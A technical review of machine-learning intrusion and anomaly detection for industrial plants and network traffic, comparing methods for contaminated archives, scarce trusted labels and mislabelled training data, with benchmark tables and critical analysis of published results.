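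The most relevant test used synthetic thermal images of a solar power plant, generated by a neural network trained on recordings from a real plant. The evidence came from two rules: consecutive images should be similar, and an image's average temperature should be close to the day's average.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Detector trained on clean data | 0.949 |
| Detector trained with 10% contamination | 0.905 |
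| The two rules alone | 0.695 |
| Contaminated detector corrected with the rules | 0.935 |

The correction recovered about two thirds of the loss, even though the rules were poor detectors on their own. This is encouraging because plant engineers can often write such rules without any training data. But the images were simulated, and the test covered abnormal plant behaviour rather than an intruder trying to avoid detection. An intruder who changed the readings slowly and kept them close to the daily average would satisfy both rules.

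Adding weak evidence can make a detector much worse. On a dataset of metal parts, a contaminated detector had an AUC of 0.804, and CLIP, which supplied the evidence, had 0.600 alone. Combining them gave 0.599, while soft LOE reached 0.923. In that comparison, the combined score was within 0.004 of CLIP's own on five of seven datasets, so the evidence largely determined the result. Evidence can also have too little effect. When an isolation forest supplied it for a detector called COPOD, the AUC often barely changed. A likely reason is that the formula adds two numbers on unrelated scales, so a β that suits one pair of methods can be far too large or small for another.

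The paper also proposes setting β automatically by giving more influence to whichever source is more confident. Confidence is a poor substitute for accuracy. The published formula also calculates confidence from each record's rank among the test records. If there are few ties, any two methods produce the same set of ranks, so β should be close to 1 regardless of the quality of the evidence. A safer approach is to stage a few harmless test attacks and check whether the correction raises their scores above those of normal records.

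In the SWaT comparison from August 2026, ordinary PCA held up well without any special protection. The comparison didn't include IAD, DUAD, LOE or EPHAD, so an operator considering one of the more complicated methods should first test it against PCA on the plant's own data.

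## How much do a few trusted labels help?

Most operators have some records that somebody has checked. An incident report may give the exact hours of an attack, or engineers may have reviewed a week of readings and found nothing wrong. Known attacks can be used to train a detector to recognize abnormal data, and verified normal periods to train it to recognize normal data. Both sets are usually tiny compared with the archive, so training has to combine them with many unchecked records.

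### Pulling and pushing with Deep SAD

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, added labels to Deep SVDD, the network that learns to place normal records close to a central point. If d(x) is the distance of a record x from that point, their method, Deep SAD, minimises

(1/(n + m)) Σ d(x_i)² + (η/(n + m)) Σ (d(v_j)²)^(y_j) + (λ/2) Σ ‖W_l‖²

The first sum runs over the n unlabelled records and pulls all of them towards the centre, as Deep SVDD does. The second runs over the m verified records v_j, where y_j is +1 for a normal record and −1 for an attack. A verified normal record adds d² to the loss, while a known attack adds 1/d², which shrinks as the attack moves outwards. Ruff and colleagues also tried −d² for attacks, but that loss has no minimum and training diverged. The number η sets the weight of the verified records, and the last term keeps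 the network's weights W_l small. The anomaly score for a new record is d.

In most of the experiments η is 1, so a verified normal record adds as much to the loss as an unverified one. Verifying a normal week then doesn't help unless the operator raises η or uses that week for something else, such as positioning the centre or setting the threshold. A higher η could help with rare operating states, since at η = 10, 300 verified start-up records would count as much as 3,000 unlabelled ones.

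Unlabelled copies of a known attack weaken the effect of its labels. Suppose an attack left 1,200 nearly identical records, and the operator has labelled 10 of them. The other 1,190 still pull the attack inwards, so its share of the loss is proportional to 1,190d² + 10η/d². If the network can move the attack without disturbing anything else, the loss is lowest at d = (10η/1,190)^(1/4), which is 0.30 when η is 1 and 0.96 when η is 100. Whether 0.30 is far enough to separate the attack from the normal records depends on how tightly the network packs those records.

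Ruff and colleagues tested Deep SAD mainly on images, treating one class as normal and the other nine as anomalies. The labelled anomalies came from only one of the nine. On CIFAR-10, about 50 labelled images raised the AUC from 0.609 to 0.726. The labelled class made up a ninth of the test anomalies, so detecting it perfectly would have added at most 0.043. Most of the gain must have come from better detection of the eight classes without labels.

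Labels didn't stop contamination from doing damage, though. In the next table, labelled anomalies make up 5% of the training data, and contamination of the unlabelled part rises from 0% to 20%:

| Images | Isolation forest, no labels | Deep SVDD, no labels | Deep SAD, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.854 → 0.787 | 0.928 → 0.815 | 0.967 → 0.866 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.916 → 0.884 | 0.892 → 0.693 | 0.905 → 0.748 |
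| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 0.600 → 0.579 | 0.609 → 0.570 | 0.779 → 0.685 |

Deep SAD always beat the same network trained without labels. But on the clothing images, an isolation forest with no labels did far better than Deep SAD once the data were contaminated.

Results were also mixed on six tabular datasets, which look more like a plant's sensor readings. With 1% of the training data labelled and no contamination, Deep SAD reached an AUC of 0.986 on thyroid records, compared with 0.720 for Deep SVDD. A one-class SVM reached 0.983 there without labels and beat Deep SAD on four of the six datasets, though it had an advantage because the researchers tuned its settings on part of the test data. Even so, an operator should try a simple unlabelled detector before crediting the labels with a good result.

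Deep SAD is still in use. *Multimodal Learning for Arcing Detection in Pantograph-Catenary Systems* (2026) uses it to detect electrical arcing between trains and their overhead lines.

### Subtracting the hidden attacks

Deep SAD treats every unlabelled record as normal. Positive-unlabelled learning instead treats the archive as a mixture of normal records and hidden attacks, and uses the labelled attacks to estimate what the hidden ones contribute. ("Positive" here means "attack".)

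Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Positive-Unlabeled Anomaly Detection for Contaminated Unlabeled Data*, apply this idea to autoencoders and Deep SVDD. Let L_n be the loss for treating a record as normal and L_a the loss for treating it as an attack, as in Latent Outlier Exposure. If a share ε of the archive consists of attacks, then

(1 − ε) × average L_n over normal records = average L_n over the archive − ε × average L_n over attacks

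Nobody knows which archive records are normal, but the right-hand side needs only the archive and a sample of attacks. The full quantity to minimise, called the risk, is

R = ε A[L_a] + U[L_n] − ε A[L_n]

where A[ ] is an average over the labelled attacks and U[ ] an average over the unlabelled archive.

Suppose 3% of the archive consists of attacks, and L_n is currently 1 for normal records and 9 for attacks. The archive average is 0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 9 = 1.24. Subtracting 0.03 × 9 leaves 0.97, which is the normal records' contribution. This cancels the inward pull of the hidden attacks, so in the earlier example the 1,190 unlabelled copies would no longer counteract the 10 labelled ones.

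The difference U[L_n] − ε A[L_n] should never be negative, because it estimates an average of losses that are never negative. In practice it can become negative when only a few attacks are labelled, because the network can raise L_n on those records without raising it on the hidden attacks. Takahashi and colleagues found that the training loss often diverged towards negative infinity, so they minimise the absolute value of the difference.

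The formula needs ε, which this literature calls the class prior. In the example, assuming 15% instead of 3% would give 1.24 − 1.35 = −0.11. Takahashi and colleagues assume that the operator knows ε, so their good results on eight datasets don't show how well the method works with a bad guess. Programs can estimate ε by comparing the labelled attacks with the archive, but *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) notes that simple ways of doing this overestimate it when the classes overlap. Normal records that look like attacks then count as attacks, and training pushes them outwards, which would cause false alarms. The share can also change over time. *Prior shift estimation for positive unlabeled data* (2025) gives an example in which the class prior is 20% in the training data and 80% later. Training needs the share in the archive, even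 if the share is different during the next intrusion.

An operator who only wants to rank records does not need to know ε, because contamination leaves the ideal order unchanged. A classifier trained to tell labelled attacks from the archive therefore learns the right ranking, but only for attacks like the labelled ones. Takahashi and colleagues illustrate this with a small artificial dataset. Ordinary positive-unlabelled learning drew its boundary between the normal records and the known anomalies, and missed new kinds of anomaly that fell on the normal side. They therefore combined it with an anomaly detector.

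### When the labelled attacks aren't typical

The subtraction assumes that labelled attacks have the same distribution as hidden ones. *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) calls this the "selected completely at random" assumption. *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mansouri and Ben-David, 2025) points out that most work in the field relies on this assumption, a known class prior, or both.

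Labelled attacks are rarely a random sample of all attacks. Operators label the attacks they notice, and an attack that overflows a tank is much easier to notice than one that understates its level by a few millimetres. Suppose again that attacks make up 3% of the archive, but only a third of them are frozen readings like the labelled ones, and the rest are slow manipulations. The formula subtracts frozen readings at three times their real share and doesn't subtract slow manipulations at all. Training then overcorrects for frozen readings and still teaches the detector to treat slow manipulations as normal.

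A better value for ε in this case is 1%, the share of hidden attacks that resemble the labelled ones. That would cancel the frozen readings correctly and leave the slow attacks as ordinary contamination. So even a perfect estimate of the total number of attacks can give the wrong ε.

### Ten labelled defects per product

The most favourable recent results come from photographs of factory products. In *Multi-Cue Anomaly Detection and Localization under Data Contamination*, Das and Bhuyan (2026) trained on image sets in which 10% to 20% of the supposedly normal images showed defects, plus ten labelled defects per product type. They also made artificial defects by pasting textures onto normal images. Their training method gives less weight to images with a high loss, since these are more likely to be mislabelled.

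The finished detector combines three cues: how far a picture's score lies from a reference distribution, how uncertain a classifier's prediction is, and how strongly the most suspicious regions stand out. The uncertainty cue is an odd choice, because it is equally low whether the classifier confidently labels a picture as defective or as fine, but it has a weight of only 10%.

Das and Bhuyan's method builds on an earlier one, adaptive deviation learning (ADL), which uses the first cue and no real labelled defects. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of what the labels contributed. The figures are AUCs at 10% contamination:

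| Method | MVTec AD (15 product types) | VisA (12 product types) |
|---|---|---|
| ADL, no labelled defects | 0.924 | 0.845 |
| First cue only, trained with ten labelled defects | 0.941 | 0.898 |
| All three cues | 0.955 | 0.908 |

If the two systems were otherwise trained alike, the labels added about 0.02 on one benchmark and 0.05 on the other. The whole method's gain over ADL grew to 0.056 and 0.067 at 20% contamination. Most of the benefit from labels came from the first ten labelled examples.

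The test favoured the labels because Das and Bhuyan drew the labelled defects at random from the same pool as the hidden ones, which made them typical of that pool. The other rival methods weren't designed to use real labelled defects either, so beating them is little evidence of how well this one uses its labels.

A plant's detector could also be trained on a few real attacks and many artificial ones, with less weight on doubtful records. Engineers could make the artificial attacks by freezing or shifting recorded readings. The image features and pasted textures don't apply to plant data, and reducing the weight of high-loss records has the same drawbacks as IAD's reweighting when operating states are rare or attacks are repetitive.

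The number ten also doesn't apply directly to plant data. Ten photographs show ten separate defects, but ten consecutive seconds of a frozen water level are hardly more than one example, so it makes more sense to count attacks than records.

### Labelled history against unlabelled detectors

In *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Zhong, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained supervised detectors on the labelled first half of each series and tested them on the second half. SWaT had 21 labelled attack periods for training and 14 for testing, and WADI had 7 for training and 6 for testing. Their own detector, STAND, is a small recurrent network that reads each window forwards and backwards and classifies every time step. They trained most of the unsupervised detectors on a separate recording of normal operation.

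The table shows the AUC and then VUS-PR, a summary of precision and recall that tolerates small timing errors:

| Detector | Uses labels | SWaT | WADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | No | 0.92 / 0.77 | 0.85 / 0.29 |
| Convolutional network (CNN) | No | 0.92 / 0.82 | 0.87 / 0.35 |
| Random forest | Yes | 0.91 / 0.80 | 0.85 / 0.64 |
| ExtraTrees (a similar tree method) | Yes | 0.89 / 0.54 | 0.95 / 0.74 |
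| STAND | Yes | 0.91 / 0.80 | 0.73 / 0.40 |

On WADI, ExtraTrees trained with seven labelled attacks scored double the CNN's VUS-PR, though some of that advantage may come from training on normal data recorded closer to the test period. On SWaT, the labels made no visible difference to the scores, but the ten-hour attack supplies about 84% of the attack records in the test half, so the scores mostly measure whether a detector caught that attack. Plots of the scores over time show more benefit from labels. Two unsupervised networks responded clearly to little besides the long attack, while STAND, which used labels, also responded to several shorter ones.

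Zhong and colleagues report a much larger advantage. Averaged over five datasets and six measures, STAND scored 54.7 and the best unsupervised detector scored 47.1. Much of this gap comes from two measures that members of the same team proposed. One measures how confident and consistent the scores are, and the other measures how well alarms line up with attacks in time. Without those two, STAND leads the best unsupervised detector by about 1.8 points. The CNN has a higher average AUC than STAND, 0.849 to 0.809.

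They also conclude that five to seven labelled events are enough to overtake unsupervised detectors. This rests largely on their confidence measure, and it is hard to square with their main results. On SWaT, STAND scored 16.7 on that measure with seven labelled attacks and 30.6 with fifteen, while five unsupervised networks scored between 37 and 39 in the main comparison. The AUC on PSM, the set of server measurements, gives a different picture again:

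| Labelled events in training | STAND | PCA, no labels |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| 23 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 35 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 43 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

The test set for each row is the data left after that row's training period, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Still, STAND's drop in the last row suggests that the result depends heavily on which events fall in the training data, so the break-even point of seven attacks isn't reliable enough to plan around.

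### Attacks of a kind nobody has labelled

*A False Sense of Security?* (Kus, Wolsing and colleagues, 2022) tested supervised classifiers on attacks that differ from the labelled ones. The data were 274,628 network packets from a laboratory gas pipeline, with 35 types of attack in seven categories. The researchers trained three classifiers (a random forest, an SVM and a recurrent network) several times, leaving out a different category or type of attack each time.

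Recall on some types of attack fell to between 3.2% and 14.7%. One detailed result was even lower, with the random forest catching only 2.2% of malicious parameter commands when its training data left out that category, compared with 97.8% when the data included it. Precision hardly changed, so an operator who checked only what share of alarms were real attacks would not have noticed the drop in recall.

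The classifiers did catch some unfamiliar attacks. Function codes are numbers that tell a device what to do, and the random forest and the recurrent network found nearly all packets with malicious ones without training on that category. Scanning attacks in the training data also used codes that never occur in normal operation, so the classifiers had probably learned to treat such codes as malicious. The classifiers also caught false pressure readings of 0 or 6.9 × 10³¹ without training on those attacks, but recall fell sharply for an attack that mostly sent readings within the normal range. Kus and colleagues conclude that the classifiers had mainly learned signatures of known attacks rather than how the pipeline normally behaves.

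These results are compatible with the good ones on WADI because the two experiments tested the labels differently. Zhong and colleagues tested on later attacks, whether or not they resembled earlier ones, while Kus and colleagues deliberately removed everything in a category. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of familiar attacks and 5% of new kinds, and an unsupervised detector catches 70% of both at the same false-positive rate. The classifier catches more attacks overall as long as fewer than 28% of them are new. It would score higher on many benchmarks but still miss nearly every new kind of attack, and an intruder who knows which attacks the plant has recorded can choose a different one.

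STAND failed in this way on SWaT, giving a score near zero to an attack in which the tank level dropped sharply. Zhong and colleagues explain that its training labels contained nothing similar. The unsupervised detectors they plotted also missed that attack, so training without labels doesn't guarantee that a detector will catch new kinds of attack.

The type of model also matters. The classifiers in the pipeline experiment only had to separate two labelled groups, whereas Deep SAD also has to keep normal records close together. In Ruff and colleagues' experiments with about 1% of the data labelled, an ordinary classifier had an AUC of 0.556 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.726 for Deep SAD. On the clothing images, the classifier reached 0.744, below the 0.892 that Deep SVDD achieved without labels. An operator with a few known attacks should therefore use them as labelled examples when training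 an anomaly detector, or run a classifier alongside one, rather than replace the detector.

### Which records should an analyst check?

Some labels take almost no effort to obtain. Zhong and colleagues suggest collecting them from emergency shutdown logs, incident investigations and maintenance orders. Many of these events will be equipment faults rather than attacks, and severe and obvious events are more likely to be recorded than slow ones, so the labels are useful examples but a poor sample of what is hidden in the archive.

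Analysts can also label more records themselves, and active learning means choosing the most useful records to label. *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2026) covers the case where the only labels are for attacks. The simplest approach is to check the records with the highest anomaly scores. For the water tank's detector at its 5 mm threshold, two in five alarms were real, and attacks made up 1% of all records. An analyst would need to check about 25 alarms to find ten attack records, compared with about 1,000 records chosen at random.

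That fortyfold saving applies only to attacks that the detector can already find, not to those it has learned to treat as normal. The labelled attacks would also be unrepresentative, which positive-unlabelled learning handles badly. Checking records on which several detectors disagree could reveal some of the attacks the detector misses. The analyst should also check some periods chosen at random, which can reveal attacks that every detector misses and give an estimate of ε.

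Labelling one stretch from each of many events is also better than labelling every second of one event. Ruff and colleagues found that detection improved as the labelled anomalies became more varied. Adding more labels of a single kind helped less and less. On CIFAR-10, the first 50 or so labels raised the AUC by 0.117, and the next 1,200 added only 0.093.

An analyst in a real plant could need fewer labels by choosing carefully which records to label, but how many fewer is uncertain. Ruff and colleagues and Das and Bhuyan sampled their labelled anomalies at random, and Zhong and colleagues used theirs in the order they occurred, so none of them compared carefully chosen records with random ones. An operator could make that comparison on past incidents by giving two copies of a detector the same number of labels, one set chosen carefully and the other at random, and testing both on attacks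 that neither has seen.

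## What can be done when the labels exist but some are wrong?

Some archives have a label on every record, usually from a firewall rule, a blacklist or a script, and some of those labels are wrong. A classifier trained on the archive learns the errors too. The damage depends on how many labels are wrong and whether they mark attacks as normal or normal records as attacks.

### Why the direction of the errors matters

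Label noise is symmetric when attacks and normal records are equally likely to be mislabelled. In traffic studies, asymmetric noise usually means that some attacks are labelled normal but all normal records are labelled correctly.

Suppose 100 connections are so alike that a classifier has to give them all the same answer, and 70 of them are attacks. If the labels are right, the classifier raises an alarm for all 100. But if 40% of the attacks are labelled normal, only 42 connections have an attack label, so the classifier lets all 100 through and misses 70 attacks.

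The reverse error, labelling normal connections as attacks, causes false alarms. Suppose 30 of another 100 connections are attacks. With the right labels, the classifier raises no alarms. If 40% of the 70 normal connections are labelled as attacks, 30 + 28 = 58 connections have an attack label, and the classifier raises 70 false alarms.

More generally, let p be the true share of attacks among similar records, a the share of attacks labelled normal, and b the share of normal records labelled as attacks. The share with an attack label is then

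(1 − a)p + b(1 − p)

and a classifier that follows the majority raises an alarm when this exceeds one half:

| Labelling errors | True share of attacks needed for an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 40% of attacks labelled normal | 83% |
| 40% of normal records labelled as attacks | 17% |
| 40% of both | 50% |
| 60% of attacks labelled normal | No share is high enough |

Symmetric noise doesn't move the cut-off, but the classifier needs more data. At 40% noise, the difference between attack-heavy and normal-heavy groups shrinks to a fifth of its true size, so measuring it equally well takes roughly 25 times as many records.

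The labels in the last row of the table can still be usable. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives the usual condition for learning from such labels: a and b must add up to less than 1, so one of them may exceed one half. If 60% of attacks are labelled normal (a = 0.6) and there are no errors the other way (b = 0), a group made up entirely of attacks still has 40% attack labels, while a normal group has none. Lowering the alarm cut-off from 50% to (1 − a + b)/2, which is 20% here, restores the right decision. This requires knowing a and b, and the errors must affect all attacks at about the same rate.

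### Robust training and purification

Robust training keeps every record but tries to stop the model from learning the wrong labels. One way is to change the loss. If p is now the probability that the model gives to a record's label, ordinary training minimises −log p, which grows without limit as p approaches zero. A confidently contradicted label therefore has a large effect. Generalised cross-entropy (GCE) minimises

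(1 − p^q) / q

instead, with q usually at 0.7. This multiplies each record's influence on training by p^q. A label to which the model gives a probability of 0.9 keeps 93% of its influence, and one at 0.01 keeps only 4%. The method assumes that labels the model finds implausible are mostly wrong, but a correct label on a rare attack can look just as implausible.

Co-teaching trains two networks side by side. In each batch, each network selects the records on which it has the lowest loss, and the other network trains on those. The networks start from different random states, so they tend to make different mistakes and can filter out some of each other's. The method depends on wrong labels being harder to fit than right ones early in training. It also requires someone to choose what share of the records to keep.

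Yao, Hou and colleagues, in *Gedss*, compared these methods on three traffic datasets. Their own method also uses two networks, each trained on half of the data and used to check the other half. Records with suspicious labels become unlabelled, and the two networks jointly guess new labels for them. The table gives accuracy when 40% of attacks were labelled normal:

| Method | NSL-KDD | CICIDS2017 | BoT-IoT |
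|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.5% | 88.9% | 69.8% |
| GCE | 26.5% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Co-teaching | 91.2% | 98.0% | 82.4% |
| Gedss | 94.5% | 98.8% | 96.6% |

GCE beat ordinary training on two of the three datasets at 20% noise, but did far worse than ordinary training at 40%. A likely reason is that the mislabelled attacks made "normal" by far the most common label, and once the model began to favour it, the loss gave the remaining attack labels almost no influence. The 11.1% is one ninth, the score a model would get by giving the same answer every time on nine equally common classes.

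Purification looks for wrong labels and removes or corrects them before the final training. Its best-known form is confident learning, developed by Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang. A model predicts a label for each record without having trained on that record, and the program compares the prediction with the recorded label. If records labelled "attack" get an average attack probability of 0.7, a record labelled "normal" with an attack probability of 0.85 is probably a mislabelled attack. Each class has its own average because the model may be less sure about some classes than others.

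Confident learning assumes that the chance of a record being mislabeled depends only on its true class. It also needs enough correct labels in each class for the model's predictions to contradict the wrong ones. *When Label Noise Meets Class Imbalance* (2026) notes that general-purpose methods have difficulty handling the complex features of malware, and describes MalWhiteout, which therefore combines confident learning with several models.

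Wrong labels are particularly harmful when an attack is new and only a handful of examples exist. *Network Intrusion Detection Adaptability under Spurious Labels* (Zhao, Di Monda and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that have to learn new attacks from so few examples. Its method removes the suspicious examples and generates artificial ones from the statistics of the rest. When 10% to 50% of the new labels were wrong, this raised the F1-score for new attacks by up to 52% compared with using all the labels as they were.

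### A vote among groups of features

Yang, Zheng and colleagues, in *CoLD*, which they presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, start from the observation that different kinds of traffic look alike in many respects. Two malware families called Tiggre and Caphaw, for example, produce connections of almost the same length and total size. Yang and colleagues call this local consistency. In MALTLS-22, a dataset of encrypted traffic with 22 kinds of malware, a statistical test on some features found no clear difference between more than 80 pairs of traffic types. Even some of the 20 most useful features overlapped considerably. (Such a test can also miss a difference because a class has few records, so the count may overstate the similarity.)

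Their causal account is that a few features determine what a connection is, and others only accompany them. If a Tiggre connection is labelled "Caphaw", the features that identify Tiggre contradict the label, but its length and size are consistent with it. Training therefore pushes the model to rely on length and size, which makes the next Tiggre connection harder to recognise. This plausibly explains why wrong labels do so much harm in traffic data, but the experiments don't test it directly, because they measure how well the whole method works rather than which features a model comes to rely on.

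CoLD purifies a dataset in five steps:

1. It reorders the features so that strongly correlated ones are next to each other.
2. It cuts the list into overlapping subsets. Four subsets with 75% overlap worked best on MALTLS-22.
3. It trains a network, without using labels, to give the subsets of one record similar codes and to rebuild the whole record from each code. During training it replaces some values with values from other records, so that the network can't depend on any one feature.
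4. It sorts the codes into groups with a mixture of bell curves, one for each class, so that every subset of a record votes for a class. A classifier connects the groups to the class names.
5. It calculates the share of subsets whose vote differs from the recorded label, and keeps a record only if that share is zero.

Suppose a malware connection is labelled normal, and three of its four subsets vote for malware. The share of votes against the label is 0.75, so the program removes the record. But the program also removes an unusual normal connection with the right label if a single subset votes for malware. If each subset voted correctly 95% of the time and the votes were independent, the rule would discard 19% of the correctly labelled records. The real loss should be smaller because the subsets overlap, but overlap also makes the subsets more likely to share a mistake and leave a wrong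 label in the data.

Yang and colleagues added errors to 10% to 80% of the training labels and left the test labels alone. They used MALTLS-22 and the version of CICIDS-2017 that Engelen and colleagues had corrected, cut down to nine classes of more similar size. The scores below are F1-scores averaged over all classes, so a rare attack counts as much as normal traffic. The three figures are for no noise, then 40% and 60% of attacks labelled normal:

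| Method | MALTLS-22 | CICIDS-2017 |
|---|---|---|
| ACID (intrusion classifier, no remedy for wrong labels) | 0.924 → 0.695 → 0.025 | 0.993 → 0.890 → 0.057 |
| Co-teaching | 0.935 → 0.733 → 0.027 | 0.997 → 0.858 → 0.062 |
| Co-teaching+ (prefers records on which the networks disagree) | 0.911 → 0.866 → 0.030 | 0.997 → 0.971 → 0.063 |
| MCRe (removes records far from typical members of their class) | 0.885 → 0.855 → 0.844 | 0.989 → 0.937 → 0.833 |
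| CoLD | 0.930 → 0.908 → 0.865 | 0.997 → 0.983 → 0.954 |

CoLD was clearly the best method at high noise. With 20% label noise or less, Co-teaching+ came within 0.04 of CoLD on MALTLS-22 and nearly matched it on CICIDS-2017, so an operator who expects few label errors may not need a more elaborate method.

Filtering accounts for only part of CoLD's gain. With 40% symmetric noise on MALTLS-22, CoLD scored 0.918 with filtering and 0.859 without it, while Co-teaching+ scored 0.747. Learning the codes without labels therefore seems to help a lot by itself. Reordering the features added only 0.001 on MALTLS-22 and about 0.02 on CICIDS-2017.

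Yang and colleagues also added CoLD to two systems that detect intruders in the OpTC logs. When 40% of attacks were labelled normal, CoLD raised the systems' F1-scores from 0.85 and 0.86 to 0.94. At 10%, it raised them by less than 0.01. They present this as a test in a realistic enterprise network, but the wrong labels were again artificial, and OpTC's official labels also contain errors.

The F1-score also depended on the number of subsets and their overlap. Across 16 combinations of these settings on MALTLS-22, it ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 at 40% symmetric noise, and the main results use the best combination. An operator can't choose settings this way without correct labels. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) describes the same difficulty for such methods in general.

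### Why do the scores collapse above 50%?

Yang and colleagues suggest that co-teaching fails at 60% noise because it can't extract enough useful knowledge from the data. A simpler explanation is that more than half of each attack type is then labelled normal, so a model that follows the most common label for each attack type will call everything normal. Such a model would have an average F1-score of 0.023 on MALTLS-22, where 37% of the records are normal, and 0.055 on CICIDS-2017. The collapsed methods in the table scored between 0.025 and 0.063.

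Their symmetric noise produces the same collapse because it also labels 60% of attacks as normal. Yao and colleagues instead spread symmetric errors over all the other classes, so the true label was still the most common at 60% noise. Models trained the ordinary way were still between 79% and 89% accurate.

So the information needed to recognise attacks survives 60% noise, and a lower alarm cut-off might have made some of the collapsed classifiers usable, but neither group tested that. It is also unclear how CoLD does so well. At 80% asymmetric noise it still scored 0.840 on MALTLS-22, although four in five records of every kind of malware were labelled "normal". Yang and colleagues argue that errors are spread thinly over many classes. That is true of normal records labelled as attacks, but here every error was malware labelled "normal". Matching each group of records to a different class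 would solve the problem, because the truly normal group would take the "normal" label and no malware group could then have it. They don't describe such a rule, so the results above 50% noise need independent confirmation more than the others.

### Working back from missed attacks

In *X-WAD*, Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin (2026) found real labelling errors in the SR-BH2020 dataset by investigating why their detectors missed obvious attacks. The dataset contains 907,813 requests to a web server, of which 525,193 were labelled normal. A web firewall supplied the original labels, and the dataset's creators then corrected some by hand and with scripts.

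The detectors were two language models trained only on requests labelled normal. A language model gives each piece of text a probability based on the text around it. A request's anomaly score is the average of how unexpected its pieces are, so an analyst can also colour each piece by how unexpected it was. One missed request contained a command to print the server's list of user accounts, a classic sign of an attack, but both models had rated that command as likely.

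Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin suspected that the models' training data already contained the command. They collected attack patterns from the missed requests, searched for them among the requests labelled normal, and relabelled the matches as attacks. They concluded that about 125,000 requests had the wrong label, which is about 13.8% of the dataset and nearly one in four of the requests labelled normal.

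| Model | Attacks missed, before → after | False-positive rate, before → after | F1-score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large | 24.0% → 3.0% | 1.7% → 2.3% | 0.862 → 0.983 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 14.8% → 2.1% | 5.1% → 1.1% | 0.913 → 0.988 |

The two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable because the relabelled requests were added to the attacks in the test set. Still, most of the improvement must be real. Even if ModernBERT had caught all the added requests, it would have missed no more than 4.0% of the original attacks. The same calculation gives 2.8% for SmolLM2.

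A bigger concern is that the patterns came from attacks in the test set. Removing a pattern from the training data should make the models treat it as anomalous again, so better detection of those same attacks is to be expected. The result is weak evidence about attacks with other patterns, and a search that starts from recognised attacks can't find a kind of attack that nobody has labelled. Detection also improved less for one class, protocol manipulation, than for the rest.

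The correction can also create new errors. Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin checked only some of the changed labels by hand and accept that a few normal requests may now be labelled as attacks. They argue that such mistakes are less dangerous because they cause false alarms that an analyst can see and correct, whereas a mislabelled attack stays hidden. That is reasonable, but the new scores can't be used to tell how common these mistakes are, because the test counts a correct detection whenever the detector flags a harmless request that the search relabelled as an attack.

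Random samples would help with both problems. If an analyst checks 300 randomly chosen changed labels and finds no mistakes, the error rate among all the changed labels is probably below 1%, or fewer than about 1,250 requests. A second sample, from the requests still labelled normal, could reveal attacks that match none of the patterns.

### A loss that estimates which labels are wrong

GCE reduces the influence of doubtful labels without reporting which ones it doubts. Leeney, Handley and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Bayesian Anomaly Mitigation*, propose a loss that does both. For a record x with label y, it is

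−log[(1 − π(x)) p(y|x) + π(x) q(y|x)]

Here p is the ordinary prediction, π(x) is the estimated chance that a record like x has an unreliable label, and q describes how unreliable labels are distributed. The network learns all three together. The probability that a particular label is unreliable is the second term divided by the sum in brackets.

If an attack is labelled normal, p gives "normal" a probability of 0.05, π is 0.2, and q gives "normal" 0.9, then the two terms are 0.04 and 0.18. The label therefore has a 0.82 probability of being unreliable, and it has only 18% of its usual influence on the prediction. The probabilities in q must add up to 1, so q can't fit all labels well at once. This discourages the network from treating every difficult record as mislabelled.

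Leeney and colleagues tested the loss on CIFAR-10 photographs, not on traffic. They mislabelled images from some classes in one direction, such as cats as dogs. At 40% noise, the loss gave an accuracy of 0.814, compared with 0.802 for GCE and 0.784 for ordinary training. The network also learned the direction of the errors for all four affected classes. When labels were replaced at random, the network had less to learn from, and at 60% noise GCE was slightly better (0.843 to 0.834). They didn't compare the loss with co-teaching or confident learning.

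At 60% noise in one direction, accuracy fell to 0.642 and some wrong labels went undetected. This is hard to avoid because, under the formula, different explanations can fit the same labels equally well. If 60% of a group of similar records are labelled normal and 40% attack, the records could be attacks with many wrong labels, normal traffic with fewer wrong labels, or a real mixture. The result then depends on how the network generalises from other records. An operator could still use the probabilities to decide which labels to check first.

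### Wrong labels and unknown attacks

A classifier can only recognise the attack types it was trained on, so detecting a new type requires a separate test. *When Unknown Threat Meets Label Noise* (2025) presents AEGIS-Net, which combines that test with label correction. AEGIS-Net represents each class by several typical examples instead of one, and corrects labels using differences in how densely records cluster around those examples. The corrected labels help the network group records of the same class more closely. It then classifies a new record as an unknown attack if the record is far from its nearest neighbours.

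With 50% asymmetric noise on MAL_TLS2023, a dataset of encrypted malware traffic, AEGIS-Net was 89.0% accurate on known attacks and scored 98.8% for detecting unknown ones. These figures are impressive because, at that noise level, the correct label can't be found by simple majority. But the nearest-neighbour test for unknown attacks requires the new attack to be absent from the training data, which is a demanding condition in practice. A few unnoticed copies labelled normal could make the attack look familiar, as happened with the nearest-neighbour detectors on SWaT.

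*Fine-Grained Detection and Analysis of Unknown Encrypted Malicious Traffic* (2026) deals more directly with that case. Its method, Sieve, is meant for archives where some mislabelled records belong to another listed class and others to none. With 50% noise on the same dataset, its accuracy and F1-score were above 94%.

### Do artificial errors resemble real ones?

Most of these experiments corrupt labels at random within a class, so every kind of attack keeps some correct labels. The remedies depend on this. But real errors often come from one faulty rule or one unnoticed intrusion, so they cluster by attack type and time, as with the hidden botnet in UGR'16 and many of the wrong labels in CICIDS2017.

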